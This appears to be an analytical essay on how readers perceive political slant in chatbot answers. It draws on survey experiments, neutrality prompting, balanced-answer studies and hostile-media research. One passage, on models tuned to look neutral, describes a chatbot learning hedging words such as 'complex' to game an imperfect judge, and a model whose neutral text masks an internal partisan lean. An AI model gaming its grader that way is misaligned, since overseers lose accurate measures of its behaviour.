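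When people liked a default answer, their reasons were mostly not political. According to the model's classification, 82% of these comments praised clear and concise writing, and 75% praised a respectful, neutral tone. Fewer praised balanced presentation (29%) or agreement with the reader's own view (24%). Some readers liked an answer for taking a side. One approved of Grok's answer on gun control because it stated its position at once "without trying to sugar-coat it".

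Dislike had more to do with slant. In comments on default answers they disliked, people cited one-sidedness 49% of the time, oversimplification 43%, neglect of the user's perspective 26%, and advocacy where they expected neutral analysis 24%. One person thought Claude's answer on birthright citizenship was biased because it called the opposing view "deeply difficult to defend". Low approval is therefore a better sign of perceived slant than high approval is of perceived neutrality.

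The percentages are rough because a language model assigned the reasons, and one comment could have several. The label for one-sidedness also appears to be imprecise, since the labeling model applied it to 45% of comments on disliked answers that GPT-5.4 had written to give both sides equal space. Either some readers see a two-sided answer as one-sided, or the labeling model applied the label too freely.

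### Whether unequal approval is perceived slant

Stray suggests that even the best possible answer to whether the war in Gaza is a genocide might win approval from only 20% of each side. Readers may disapprove of such an answer because it includes the other side's view at all, or because it avoids the question, even if they don't think it favours their opponents. Conversely, readers may approve of an answer because they notice that it leans their way.

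Research on how many viewpoints an answer covers offers more indirect evidence that the two differ. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports that Poole-Dayan and colleagues found a moderate negative correlation, in which models that covered more viewpoints tended to score as less politically neutral. This makes sense if a model can score as neutral by saying little that anyone would recognise as their own view, though it is surprising if neutrality means giving every side its due.

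Unequal approval could also arise for reasons unrelated to the text, for example if conservatives disliked AI more. PARETO provides a check, because the answers written to give both sides equal space scored 0.68 with the conservative side and 0.69 with the liberal side. A general dislike of AI among conservatives would have lowered the first figure too. The larger gaps for GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama therefore probably come from the content of their default answers.

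The study also asked directly about bias, using the statement "This AI response is biased against my view". The default answers from the same four models again got better ratings from the liberal side. The researchers conclude from the correlations between the statements that they all measure one underlying attitude, as earlier research found for news credibility. The bias statement correlated most weakly with the others, but it was also the only negatively worded one, and people find such statements harder to answer. People agreed more readily that an answer was fair than that they could trust the AI.

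The gap in approval is thus probably related to perceived slant, and its direction matches the left lean that Harrison describes in the ratings of May 2025. The match is not exact for individual companies. Gemini 3 Flash Preview had about the same gap in approval as Claude, so Google no longer stands out as it did in 2025, though the model versions and the measures were different. Participants in PARETO were asked whether an answer was biased against their own view, but not whether it was biased in their favour, so we can't tell whether liberals thought the answers leaned their way, as Democrats did in 2025.

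## Experiments with neutral instructions and balanced answers

In the May 2025 study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, readers saw less left-wing slant when the models were told to be neutral. In PARETO, readers on both sides approved almost equally of answers that gave each side equal space. Readers still slightly preferred answers that argued their own side, and neither experiment tested whether the more neutral-looking answers were also more accurate.

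### The neutrality instruction of 2025

The 2025 instruction, which the Polarization Research Lab describes as a simple prompt requesting neutrality, significantly reduced the left slant that readers saw, particularly among Republicans. Readers also reported greater satisfaction with the answers. According to Harrison, they considered the neutral answers higher in quality, trusted them more, and were more likely to consider using the model that wrote them. The researchers' summaries differ on interest in future use. One reports an increase among users on average, while another reports only a modest increase among Republicans, which is the safer claim.

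These accounts give the direction of the effects but not their size, so the instruction may have removed most of the perceived slant or only a small part of it.

Republicans saw more slant in the default answers than Democrats did, so their ratings had further to move. The instruction could therefore produce a larger effect among Republicans even if it worked the same way on both groups. Suppose, with invented scores, that Republicans rated a model's default answers at −0.30 and Democrats at −0.10. An instruction that halved the perceived slant for everyone would move the Republican score by 0.15 and the Democratic score by 0.05.

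When instructed to be neutral, models more often used words such as "balance", "careful", "complex" and "sides". Westwood, Grimmer and Hall think this added ambivalence is why readers saw less slant. Their experiment is good evidence that the instruction reduced perceived slant, but weaker evidence about which change to the answers had this effect, because the instruction changed several things at once. For example, readers of Google's neutral answer on the death penalty could have been responding to its cautious language, its arguments for both sides, or both.

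Researchers could separate these explanations by adding cautious language to an answer without changing anything else. For example, an answer might call the death penalty a complex issue that needs careful consideration, then give only the case for abolition. If readers rated that answer as neutral, the cautious wording alone would be enough to change their perception.

In an earlier test, Fisher and colleagues sorted answers from several older models by how each answer approximated neutrality. When they asked Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro for political opinions, 98% of its answers presented a range of reasonable views. When they added a short prefix that imposed a political viewpoint, only 5% did so, and 93% were instead open about their slant. These figures do not measure what readers thought of the answers, but they suggest that a model's even-handedness depends heavily on its prompt.

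Anthropic already gives Claude neutral instructions on Claude.ai, so adding another there might have less effect than it did in the experiment. Harrison also says that "many" models can take a more neutral stance when prompted, so some may barely respond.

### PARETO's balanced answers

Stray and colleagues controlled the content of their balanced answers more tightly. For each question, they first had GPT-5.4 write two answers of about 150 words, each arguing one side of the issue. They instructed the model to state the arguments as facts, without attributing them to supporters, and to leave out disclaimers about having no personal opinions.

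The researchers then gave both texts back to GPT-5.4 and asked it to combine them into four short paragraphs. In the first, the model addressed the user's question and acknowledged that there were several perspectives. The second and third gave shorter versions of the two arguments at equal length, and the last summarized the trade-offs without taking a side. The answer could not exceed 150 words. The argument for the policy came first for half the questions on each issue. If one side's paragraph filled more lines than the other's, the researchers had the model write the answer again.

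Giving both sides equal space did not guarantee equal approval, because GPT-5.4 might have used weaker arguments for one side. The table shows the average approval, on the study's scale from 0 to 1, for each kind of answer GPT-5.4 wrote.

| GPT-5.4's answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
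| Default | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Comparing the last two rows also gives a newer test of neutral prompting, because one model wrote all four kinds of answer and readers received them at random. The balanced answer's approval was 0.08 higher than the default answer's on the conservative side and 0.03 lower on the liberal side, which shrank the gap between the sides from 0.12 to 0.01. If the study divided its 29,736 readings evenly among the eight kinds of answer, each kind received about 3,700, and the margin of error for these changes would be roughly ±0.02. Both changes are therefore probably real for the questions in the study, though the drop on the liberal side is small.

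The pattern resembles the 2025 result, in which neutral prompting made the most difference to Republicans, but one experiment measured perceived slant and the other measured approval. PARETO's prompt was also far more detailed than a request to be neutral. It specified the arguments, their order and their length, so its success does not show that a one-line instruction would work as well.

Balanced answers had maximum equal approval on 12 of the 20 issues. On the other eight, a default answer from Gemini, GPT or Claude had it, but none of those models did so on more than three. The balanced answer was on the frontier for 17 issues.

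### The cost of balance

People on the conservative side gave an average score of 0.74 to answers that argued their own position and 0.68 to balanced ones. On the liberal side, the scores were 0.75 and 0.69. Balanced answers therefore scored about 0.06, or 8%, lower on each side. This difference is equivalent to about a quarter of readers giving a rating one step (0.25) lower and the rest giving the same rating.

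The gain for readers on the other side was much larger. They rated opposing answers below 0.50, and replacing such an answer with a balanced one raised their approval by 0.21. If an audience is evenly divided, either one-sided answer averages 0.61 and the balanced answer averages almost 0.69. The balanced answer has the higher average until about 78% of the audience is on the same side, because above that share the majority's small loss in approval outweighs the minority's larger gain.

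The same calculation applies to a chatbot that guesses which side each user is on. If its guesses were right more than about 78% of the time, one-sided answers tailored to the user would earn more approval on average than balanced ones. A company that cared only about approval would then have a reason to tailor its answers, though not a strong one, since even perfect guesses would raise average approval by only 0.06.

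Balanced answers reduced approval much more on some issues. Conservatives' approval fell by 26% on abortion, and liberals' approval fell by 14% on moving some police funding to social services. These are the extreme cases from 40 comparisons (two sides on each of 20 issues), so chance has probably exaggerated them. The margin of error for one side on one issue is about ±0.09 by the earlier estimate. The drop on abortion is too large to be explained by chance, but the drop on police funding is less certain.

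Stray and colleagues attribute the large losses to readers who disapproved of including the other side at all. Some comments fit this explanation. After reading a balanced answer on school vouchers, one opponent wrote, "There are not two sides of this coin". However carefully the model words it, a paragraph for the other side may offend someone who considers abortion the killing of a child, or the police a danger to their neighbourhood.

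Length may also have contributed. A one-sided answer could use all 150 words to argue for the reader's position, while a balanced answer had to fit the same case into one short paragraph. Readers may have disliked the loss of arguments for their side as much as the addition of opposing ones. To separate these effects, the study would have needed another condition in which people read only the short paragraph for their own side.

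The gap between balanced answers and answers on the reader's own side almost disappeared when the question was about fairness. Agreement with the statement "This AI response is fair" was at most 2% lower, on average, for balanced answers. This is encouraging for balance, but it also reveals a weakness in fairness ratings. The one-sided answers contained no opposing case and presented disputed claims as facts, yet readers who agreed with them considered them about as fair as answers that presented both sides. People are apparently much better at noticing slant against their own views than slant in favor of them.

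Readers clearly liked 42% of the balanced answers they saw and clearly disliked 4%, compared with 34% and 14% for one-sided answers. Among written comments on balanced answers that people liked, 66% praised the answer for presenting both sides, and 40% praised it for being impartial even though it disagreed with the reader. For default answers, these figures were 29% and 19%.

People praised the balanced answers less for other qualities. Among comments on well-liked answers, 13% mentioned factual accuracy when the answer was balanced, compared with 24% for default answers. Praise for clear and concise writing fell from 82% to 72%, and praise for taking a reasoned position fell from 20% to 9%. A reader who wants to know what follows from the evidence may find an answer that gives both sides equal space less useful than an argument.

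### Whether people prefer neutral answers

In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall draws a stronger conclusion from the 2025 data, that Americans on the whole do not want an AI that echoes their views. He compares quality ratings for answers that readers had judged to be slanted towards the Republicans, slanted towards the Democrats, or unslanted. Republicans rated the Republican-slanted answers higher than Democrats and independents did, and Democrats did the same for the Democratic-slanted ones. But all three groups of readers rated the unslanted answers highest, by a wide margin.

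PARETO seems to contradict this, since its readers most approved of answers that argued their own side. The difference is in how the two studies grouped the answers. Hall's comparison sorts answers by the slant readers perceived in them. Stray and colleagues decided in advance which answers would be one-sided and assigned them to readers at random.

Grouping quality ratings by whether readers perceived a slant can make "unslanted" answers look better even when everyone read the same text. In an invented example, 100 Democrats read the same left-leaning answer. Sixty like it and rate its quality at 0.80, and the other 40 find it weak and rate it at 0.50. People who like an answer are less inclined to look for bias, so 45 of the 60 call it unslanted, compared with ten of the 40. The 55 readers who saw no slant then rate its quality at about 0.75 on average, and the 45 who saw a slant rate it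 at 0.60.

PARETO's fairness ratings suggest that readers may regard one-sided support for their own position as fair. If so, they may also report that it has no slant. Some of the answers that Democrats rated as unslanted and high in quality could have favored their side.

Sorting answers by the average judgement of all readers would reduce this problem, but the groups of answers could still differ in other ways. If Google's models, which readers rated closest to neutral, also wrote more clearly, their answers would receive higher quality ratings for reasons unrelated to politics.

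The neutrality instruction is better evidence for Hall's view, because the researchers themselves changed the prompt and readers then rated the answers higher in quality. But the experiment compared neutral answers only with default ones, not with answers written to support Democrats' or Republicans' own positions. PARETO made that comparison, and balanced answers came second.

The results can therefore be reconciled. Among readers on the conservative side in PARETO, approval rose from 0.47 for GPT-5.4's liberal argument to 0.60 for its default answer, 0.68 for its balanced answer and 0.74 for its conservative argument. Like the 2025 readers, they preferred the balanced answer to the default, but they liked the argument for their own side best. Readers on the liberal side rated the default answer slightly higher than the balanced one, presumably because the default already leaned towards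 their views.

The two studies also asked for different judgements. People may recognise that an answer is well made without approving of it, so quality ratings could favour balance more than approval ratings do. But the simplest reading is that people like balanced answers much more than answers that oppose their views, and slightly less than answers that agree with them, which is a more modest claim than Hall's.

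### Hedging, accuracy and false balance

A model can also lower its perceived slant by saying less, for example by describing every question as complex and noting only that people disagree. Such an answer offends few readers, but it does not help them understand the issue, and it is misleading where the evidence clearly supports one side.

The best-known example of misplaced neutrality is Gemini's refusal in 2024 to say whether Hitler or Elon Musk's memes had done more harm. The reply was even-handed in form, and Google quickly fixed that particular problem. Hall uses the case to distinguish neutrality from truth. He wants models to explain the trade-offs, main perspectives and uncertainty when the evidence is mixed or values conflict, but to say so when the evidence is overwhelming. He told Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea", and that some matters of fact or principle may need to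 outweigh readers' perceptions of slant.

This answers the objection in principle but leaves the harder practical problem of recognising which kind of question is being asked. A general neutrality instruction does not help the model do this, so it may improve an answer about the death penalty but worsen one about whether vaccines cause autism. Nearly all the questions in the 2025 experiment and in PARETO concerned disputed policies, so neither shows what a neutrality instruction does to answers on settled facts.

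Hall and his co-authors plan to study questions where the facts are clear. He says readers may perceive even a plain statement of facts as biased. If so, a company that adjusted its models to minimise perceived slant would push them to hedge about things that are true.

Automated grading does not reliably catch empty hedging either. Anthropic reports that Claude and GPT-5, acting as judges, disagreed on some answers that called an issue complex and said that people have different perspectives, but gave no specific detail. Claude judged these answers more strictly. This matters because the neutrality instruction produced similar vocabulary in 2025.

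False balance is a related fault, in which an answer gives two sides equal weight although one has much stronger evidence or arguments. The worry is older than chatbots. From 1949 to 1987, the Fairness Doctrine required American broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views. Hall recalls that critics of neutrality in the news said it created false equivalences and gave fringe opinions equal airtime. They also said the doctrine encouraged stations to avoid contentious subjects. A chatbot under pressure to look neutral could both create false equivalences and avoid contentious subjects.

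PARETO's readers rarely complained of false balance. They clearly disliked only 4% of balanced answers, and 10% of the comments on those disliked answers mentioned false balance, compared with 6% for default answers. If about 3,700 readings were of balanced answers, readers clearly disliked the answer in roughly 150 of them and mentioned false balance in about 15. Complaints about confusing or vague writing were twice as common, at 20%.

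The low figure is partly due to the choice of issues, since presenting two sides is easiest to defend on questions of value. Users would probably complain more, and with good reason, about a balanced answer on whether the climate is warming.

Stray and colleagues argue against leaving out a harmful idea once enough people believe it to create a recognisable controversy, because groups excluded from democratic debate are likely to turn against democracy. They accept some limits, such as incitement to imminent violence.

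That is a reasonable case for including both positions on a disputed policy, but a less convincing defence of everything said on their behalf. An answer about raising the minimum wage should include the opponents' view, but not a false statistic about job losses. PARETO's prompts required equal length for each side but did not ask the model to check the claims. Those claims came from texts the model had written under instructions to present arguments as facts. Each side had only a few dozen words, which left little room to correct the other side's errors. The ratings show only that readers on both sides approved of the result.

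### Models tuned to look neutral

Companies may be tempted to train models directly to reduce perceived slant. Hall suggests periodically surveying small groups of users and training AI systems to learn from their responses, which would be cheaper than large surveys. Stray and colleagues also propose using simulated survey respondents, validated against human ratings from their study, to evaluate new answers automatically.

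Westwood, Grimmer and Hall found that language models are currently poor at judging whether a person would see bias in another model's answer. A company that trained a chatbot to score well with such a judge would reward any feature the judge wrongly rates as neutral. If the judge gives higher scores to answers with words like "complex" and "balance", the chatbot will learn to use them, whether or not it also learns to present the arguments fairly. Its score would rise while becoming a worse measure of how readers see the answers.

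Training may also change how a model writes about politics more than it changes its internal associations. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) argues that alignment training made one model's text neutral but left partisan structure intact inside the model. When researchers gave the trained model 84 open-ended sentence beginnings to complete, it produced neutral text that covered several perspectives every time.

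The open-ended format let the model qualify its answers. *The Neutral Mask* contrasts this with political questionnaires, on which a model must agree or disagree and cannot reply that there are arguments on both sides. Models often come out left-leaning on such tests, and the study suggests that this may be an artefact of the forced choice. A chatbot might look balanced in a long answer but lean one way when a user demands a one-word verdict. Readers who rated only the long answers could not detect this.

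The finding comes from a single model, and an internal partisan structure is not necessarily harmful, because a model needs to represent what Democrats and Republicans believe to describe either side well. The structure is more concerning if it affects tasks in which the model cannot set out both sides, such as choosing which of two news stories to show first. Hall notes that AI systems increasingly act and make decisions for their users, and that even-handed text offers little protection in those cases.

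Text that people accept as fair can also influence them. Stray and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which Mernyk and co-authors tested a nonpartisan AI voter guide that drew its answers from sources. People saw the guide as trustworthy, and it affected how they intended to vote. Accurate information about candidates can give voters a good reason to change their minds, so this effect doesn't necessarily mean the guide had a hidden slant.

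## Hostile media perception and the gap between the parties

Republicans and Democrats in the blind ratings mostly agreed that chatbots lean left but disagreed about how strongly. Hostile media perception, also called the hostile media effect, is partisans' tendency to see coverage as biased against them. Psychologists studied it using television news and newspaper articles long before chatbots existed. If it explains the gap between the parties, part of the slant that people report comes from the reader rather than the answer.

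### The Beirut experiment

In September 1982, Christian militiamen massacred civilians in the Sabra and Chatilla refugee camps in Beirut, shortly after Israeli forces had moved into West Beirut. For *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (1985), Vallone, Ross and Lepper showed 144 Stanford students the same 36 minutes of network news about the massacre and Israel's responsibility for it. Of them, 68 described themselves as generally pro-Israeli, 27 as generally pro-Arab and 49 as mixed or neutral. The students watched in small groups that usually included all three kinds of viewer, then answered questions about what they had seen.

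| Average answer | Pro-Israeli viewers | Neutral viewers | Pro-Arab viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Favourable references to Israel | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Unfavourable references to Israel | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Neutral viewers likely to turn more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |

Each side thought the same broadcasts favoured the other. Vallone and his co-authors propose two reasons. The first is that people can agree about what a report contains and still disagree about whether it is fair. On average, the pro-Israeli students assigned Israel 22% of the responsibility for the massacre and the pro-Arab students assigned it 57%, so a report that put the figure at 40% would have struck both groups as unfair. The second is that the groups disagreed about the content itself, as their estimates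 of favourable and unfavourable references show. The groups still differed about fairness after the researchers adjusted statistically for this disagreement, so both reasons seem to apply.

These answers are probably not an attempt to put pressure on journalists, though partisans sometimes complain of bias for that reason. Both sides expected the news to turn neutral viewers against them, and Vallone and colleagues point out that partisans would surely prefer to believe the opposite.

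Partisans do not always see hostile bias in the news. In a telephone survey of 160 voters three days before the 1980 presidential election, 66% said the media had been fair. Among those who saw favouritism, 89% thought it went against their own candidate. After the election, the researchers asked supporters of Jimmy Carter and Ronald Reagan to rate particular articles and found no general tendency to see hostile bias. Few of these supporters felt strongly about either candidate, and most had lost interest in the campaign. The Beirut study therefore used an issue that people still cared about and recruited some of its viewers from pro-Israeli and pro-Arab student associations.

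### The absolute and the relative pattern

In the Beirut study, the two sides disagreed about the direction of the bias. This is the absolute pattern, in which each side sees neutral coverage as hostile to it. In the weaker, relative pattern, both sides agree on which way a text leans, but the side it disfavours sees more slant.

*Algorithmic or Human Source?* (Jia and Liu, 2021) reports an experiment on news headlines that found both hostile media perception and a gap between the parties. In January 2021, 511 Americans each read 15 headlines about Donald Trump, of which five were against him, five were neutral and five were favourable. A language model trained on 364,986 news stories had rewritten real headlines to lean the other way or to sound neutral, and 90 other people had checked the slant of each. The byline named a staff reporter, an "automated journalism algorithm", or both, and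 each participant saw only one kind of byline. Participants rated every headline from −5 (strongly biased against Trump) to +5 (strongly biased in his favour).

| Headlines | Byline | Trump's opponents | Trump's supporters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against Trump | Reporter | −1.98 | −2.91 | 0.93 |
| Against Trump | Algorithm | −1.95 | −3.02 | 1.07 |
| Against Trump | Both | −2.13 | −3.25 | 1.12 |
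| Neutral | Reporter | 0.38 | −0.10 | 0.48 |
| Neutral | Algorithm | 0.51 | −0.37 | 0.88 |
| Neutral | Both | 0.30 | −0.55 | 0.85 |
| For Trump | Reporter | 1.40 | 1.22 | 0.18 |
| For Trump | Algorithm | 1.51 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| For Trump | Both | 1.38 | 0.76 | 0.62 |

Trump's opponents thought the neutral headlines favoured him, while his supporters thought they were against him. When the headlines carried a reporter's byline, however, the supporters' average was too close to zero to count as a perceived slant. The two groups agreed on which way the slanted headlines leaned, but not on how strongly. The same readers therefore showed the absolute pattern with neutral text and the relative pattern with slanted text.

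### The belief that machines are impartial

People might see less hostility in a text if they think a machine wrote it, because they assume a machine has no party to support. Communication researchers call this mental shortcut the machine heuristic. In a 2001 study, people found news more credible when they believed a machine, rather than a journalist, had selected it.

Jia and Liu found little sign that the belief narrows the partisan gap. Trump's supporters and opponents disagreed about the slanted headlines whichever byline they saw. The gap was, if anything, smaller when the byline named a reporter, though the difference could be due to chance. Participants also expected human journalists to be more credible than algorithms (4.19 versus 3.75 on a seven-point scale).

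Two later experiments did find an effect. *Can AI-generated news reduce hostile media perceptions?* (2025) reports on 408 Americans in September 2022 and another 789 that November. All of them read the same article on gun regulation, which was presented as coming from *USA Today* and gave equal numbers of arguments for and against. Those who believed an AI had written it saw less hostile bias than those who believed a journalist had. Crediting the article jointly to an AI and a journalist made no overall difference.

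The researchers expected the AI label to work best among people who already thought well of AI, but in both experiments it worked only among those whose attitude was negative or moderate. This result fits poorly with the machine heuristic, because people who distrust AI should be the least likely to assume that it is impartial.

The conflict with Jia and Liu may come from differences in the material. A headline gives readers one short claim to react to, while a full article with arguments on both sides leaves more room for their beliefs about the author to influence their reactions. The two studies also measured somewhat different things, since the gun article was balanced and most of the Trump headlines were not.

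Trust and perceived impartiality can also diverge. *Can AI Become Walter Cronkite?* (2025) reports an experiment in which political news was credited to either a human journalist or a news bot. People liked and trusted the human journalists more but considered the bots less biased. So a reader might doubt a machine's competence or accuracy and still believe it has no agenda.

This belief may already be weaker for chatbots than it was for news bots. The gun experiments took place before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT, and politicians have since attacked AI models as "woke". In the study by DiGiuseppe and Robison, run in December 2025 and January 2026, Republicans who had received no warning were more likely than Democrats to say that ChatGPT was biased against their party, though most people without a warning had no strong view. Participants answered after ChatGPT had argued with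 them about economics, so their answers may partly reflect that experience.

### What the theory predicts for blind ratings

If chatbots' answers were neutral and readers followed the absolute pattern, Republicans would see a left slant and Democrats a right slant. But in both rounds of blind ratings, Democrats mostly saw a left slant too, so the results fit the relative pattern better.

These results do not refute the theory behind the Beirut study, because the theory predicts the absolute pattern only for neutral text. The simplest way to reconcile the two is that most of the answers did lean left, and partisanship increased or reduced the slant each side saw. But the same results would appear if the answers were neutral and both parties shared some reason to see them as left-leaning, such as a belief that AI companies are liberal.

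Answers with little or no slant would test the absolute pattern more directly. The perceived slant of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged almost exactly zero in May 2025. If Republicans placed its answers slightly to the left and Democrats placed them slightly to the right, the absolute pattern applies to Gemini, even though the relative pattern applies to OpenAI's o3.

Hiding the models' names probably made the gap between the parties smaller. *Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions* (Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz, 2022) tested how much a source's name matters by crediting identical neutral reports to either CNN or Fox News. In the first of its two experiments, 817 Americans read about the police in the summer of 2020 and rated the coverage from 0 (unbiased) to 4 (biased). When the report was about an officer killing a civilian, each step towards the conservative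 end of a seven-point scale added 0.17 to the rating if the report was credited to CNN, but only 0.02 if it was credited to Fox. Extreme conservatives therefore rated the CNN report about 1.0 point higher than extreme liberals did, and the Fox report about 0.1 higher. When the report was about an officer saving a civilian's life, the source's name made no reliable difference.

People using Grok or ChatGPT know which company made it, so they may disagree about slant more than the blind raters did. Democrats who dislike Elon Musk might well see a right slant in a Grok answer that they would place on the left if they didn't know it came from Grok.

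The choice of participants probably matters too. A broad survey sample includes many people with little interest in school vouchers or tariffs, who resemble the indifferent voters of 1980 more than the student activists of 1982. This may partly explain why PARETO's readers clearly disliked only 4% of the balanced answers they saw. The absolute pattern might well appear among campaigners on abortion or gun control.

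### A toy model of the party gap

A simple model helps to show how much the parties' ratings can reveal about an answer. Suppose that each party's average rating is the slant of the content plus a shift that comes from the readers:

R = s + r

D = s + d

R and D are the average ratings by Republicans and Democrats, s is the slant of the content, and r and d are the two parties' shifts. Negative numbers mean left, as in the blind ratings. Hostile media perception makes r negative, because Republicans see an answer as further left than it is, and d positive, because Democrats see it as further right.

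In an invented example, an answer has a slant of −0.20, and the shifts are −0.15 for Republicans and +0.15 for Democrats. Republicans rate the answer at −0.35 and Democrats at −0.05. Both place it on the left, which is the relative pattern. If the slant were 0, Republicans would rate the answer at −0.15 and Democrats at +0.15, which is the absolute pattern. The same shifts therefore produce both patterns in the model. Democrats see a left slant whenever the content leans left by more than their shift to the right.

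It is tempting to cancel the shifts by averaging the two parties:

(R + D) / 2 = s + (r + d) / 2

The average equals the content's slant only if the shifts are equal and opposite (r + d = 0). In the first example they are, so the average of −0.35 and −0.05 is the true slant, −0.20. But other combinations of slant and shift produce the same ratings. All the numbers in the table are invented.

| What is happening | Slant of the content | Republican shift | Democratic shift | Republican rating | Democratic rating |
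|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parties shift equally | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.15 | −0.35 | −0.05 |
| Only Republicans shift | −0.05 | −0.30 | 0 | −0.35 | −0.05 |
| Only Democrats shift | −0.35 | 0 | +0.30 | −0.35 | −0.05 |
| Both expect AI to lean left | 0 | −0.35 | −0.05 | −0.35 | −0.05 |

The average is −0.20 in every row, but the content's slant ranges from −0.35 to 0. The ratings determine the difference between the two shifts, which is always 0.30, but not their sum. A larger survey would not help, because it would only measure the same two averages more precisely.

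Rating more models helps show how they compare with one another. Suppose Republicans rate a second model at −0.20 and Democrats rate it at +0.10. If each party's shift is the same for both models, the second model is 0.15 further to the right than the first, whichever row of the table is correct. Blind ratings are therefore more reliable for ranking models than for locating the neutral point. This is a good reason to trust the contrast between OpenAI and Google more than an estimate of how far left a particular model leans.

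This problem arose in the Beirut study. The midpoint between the two partisan groups' ratings was 4.8, just below the scale's "fair" point of 5. If the two groups' shifts were equal and opposite, the coverage was close to fair. But neutral viewers rated it at 3.8, which suggests a bias against Israel. If the neutral viewers were right, the pro-Arab group's shift (2.9 points) was about three times the pro-Israeli group's (0.9).

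Vallone and colleagues advise against treating the neutral viewers as the standard. American opinion generally favoured Israel, so people who called themselves neutral may have been more pro-Israeli than they realised. Only the neutral viewers who knew less about the conflict saw a bias against Israel, while the better-informed ones gave ratings about midway between the two sides. Similarly, independents' ratings of chatbots don't necessarily measure the true slant, because independents may have leanings of their own and have heard the same claims about AI as everyone else.

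The assumption of constant shifts is also doubtful. If it held for the Trump headlines, the gap between his supporters and opponents would have been the same for every kind of headline. With a reporter's byline, however, the gap fell from 0.93 for headlines against Trump to 0.18 for headlines in his favour, so the two groups apparently differed most when the text attacked him. Because readers saw nearly all the chatbots as leaning left, the blind ratings provide little evidence about how far apart the parties would be on answers that lean right.

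Researchers could narrow down the possibilities by asking both parties to rate the slant of two equally strong answers on opposite sides of an issue, such as one for abolishing the death penalty and one for keeping it. If readers rated the first at −0.60 and the second at +0.40, the midpoint of −0.10 would estimate the shift they apply to both. Writing two equally strong arguments is difficult because it requires a prior judgement about what a neutral answer would be.

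### Whether readers mistake facts for slant

In the last row of the table, both parties see neutral answers as left-leaning. Beliefs about AI could explain this, but readers may also report a left slant when a chatbot is merely accurate. Hall accepts that this can happen, but adds in his interview with Harrison that "things we think are facts today may not be facts tomorrow and vice versa".

Westwood, Grimmer and Hall doubt that this explains their results, because both parties saw a slant and the questions mostly concern values. The agreement between parties is strong evidence against the idea that only Republicans are mislabelling facts they dislike. But if both parties associate a true statement with the Democrats, the toy model adds the same negative amount to r and d, and the ratings look the same as if the text were really slanted.

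The point about value questions is more persuasive, although answers to them also contain facts. An accurate answer is still slanted if it includes only the facts that help one side, so readers who see a slant in it are right.

The rival explanation works only if readers see a slant in answers that are accurate and leave out nothing important. They might see one in a fair report of evidence that a tariff would raise prices, since it could sound like criticism of a Republican policy. The Alibaba model's answer on the death penalty was one-sided, so the explanation does not apply to it. The explanation may therefore account for some of the perceived slant on economic topics, but not for the overall result.

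It can also be too simple to call this kind of judgement a mistake. In the Beirut study, the partisans who rated their own knowledge of the conflict highest saw the most bias against their side. One reason may be that people who know more can think of more facts that a report should have included. But the better-informed viewers were also more emotionally involved, so the study cannot fully separate the effects of knowledge and emotion. The researchers tried to measure knowledge objectively with a 16-question quiz, but they couldn't score it properly because some of the correct answers were in dispute.

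Experiments on questions with clear answers would test the rival explanation more directly, and Hall's team has said it plans to run some. *Their AI Versus Our AI* (2026) reports an experiment that uses a factual question, but it concerns countries instead of parties. It examines whether hostile media perception extends to chatbots that correct climate misinformation in China, where the false claims are framed as part of a conflict between countries. Four groups see a correction from either a foreign or a domestic AI, with or without evidence, and a fifth group is the control. This design can show whether people treat a correction differently when it comes from a rival country's AI, and whether evidence makes a difference.

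A comparable American test could ask Democrats and Republicans to rate the slant of a statement that the climate is warming, with no mention of policy. If both parties placed it on the left, they would be treating a fact as a political position, and some of the slant they see in longer answers could arise the same way. If Democrats called it neutral and only Republicans saw a slant, an association shared by both parties would poorly explain the left slant Democrats saw in May 2025.

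## Experiments that change the warning or the chatbot's slant

Experiments can show whether perceived slant comes from the text or the reader, which ratings alone cannot do, by changing one and keeping the other the same. DiGiuseppe and Robison gave every participant a chatbot with the same instructions but varied what people heard about it beforehand. Hearing that ChatGPT was biased against their party made people see more bias and resist its arguments. Other researchers have given people differently slanted chatbots or texts without any warning. The slanted text changed people's opinions, although in the one study where researchers asked, nearly half said they had noticed no bias.

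### Warnings before a conversation with ChatGPT

Between 17 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, DiGiuseppe and Robison recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six economic beliefs that most academic economists reject. These include the beliefs that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, that tax cuts pay for themselves, and that each job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. The researchers chose beliefs that would not all suit the same party, and 93% of the people in the initial pool held at least one.

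Participants rated their agreement with the belief from 0 to 4, discussed it with ChatGPT for three rounds, and then answered the question again. Anyone who switched to the economists' view scored 0. The model was GPT-4.1, which answers without extended reasoning. It was told to persuade participants of the economists' view with whatever arguments and tone would work best, but not to invent evidence.

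Just before the conversation, the researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four conditions. The control group saw only a waiting screen. A second group read an undirected warning that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to correct them, with no political direction named. A third group read a light warning that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. The version for Republicans listed mainstream media, academic sources and progressive websites, while the version for Democrats listed cable news, X and conservative websites.

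The strong warning added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read that he had once compared Donald Trump to Hitler and had given $200,000 to help re-elect Joe Biden, and they saw a photograph of him with Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read about his $1 million donation to Trump's inaugural fund and saw a photograph of him with Trump at the White House. The researchers used only true statements and real photographs to portray Altman to each group as a partisan of the other side.

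| What people saw first | Average change in agreement with the belief | Loss of persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting screen | −1.20 | – |
| Undirected warning | about −1.17 | about 2% |
| Light warning | −0.93 | 23% |
| Strong warning | −0.86 | 28% |

The figures for the undirected warning are derived from the study's regression, and that warning's effect is too small to distinguish from zero. The margins of error for the other losses are wide and overlap, at 9% to 35% for the light warning and 16% to 40% for the strong one, so the material about Altman made no detectable difference beyond the claim about training data.

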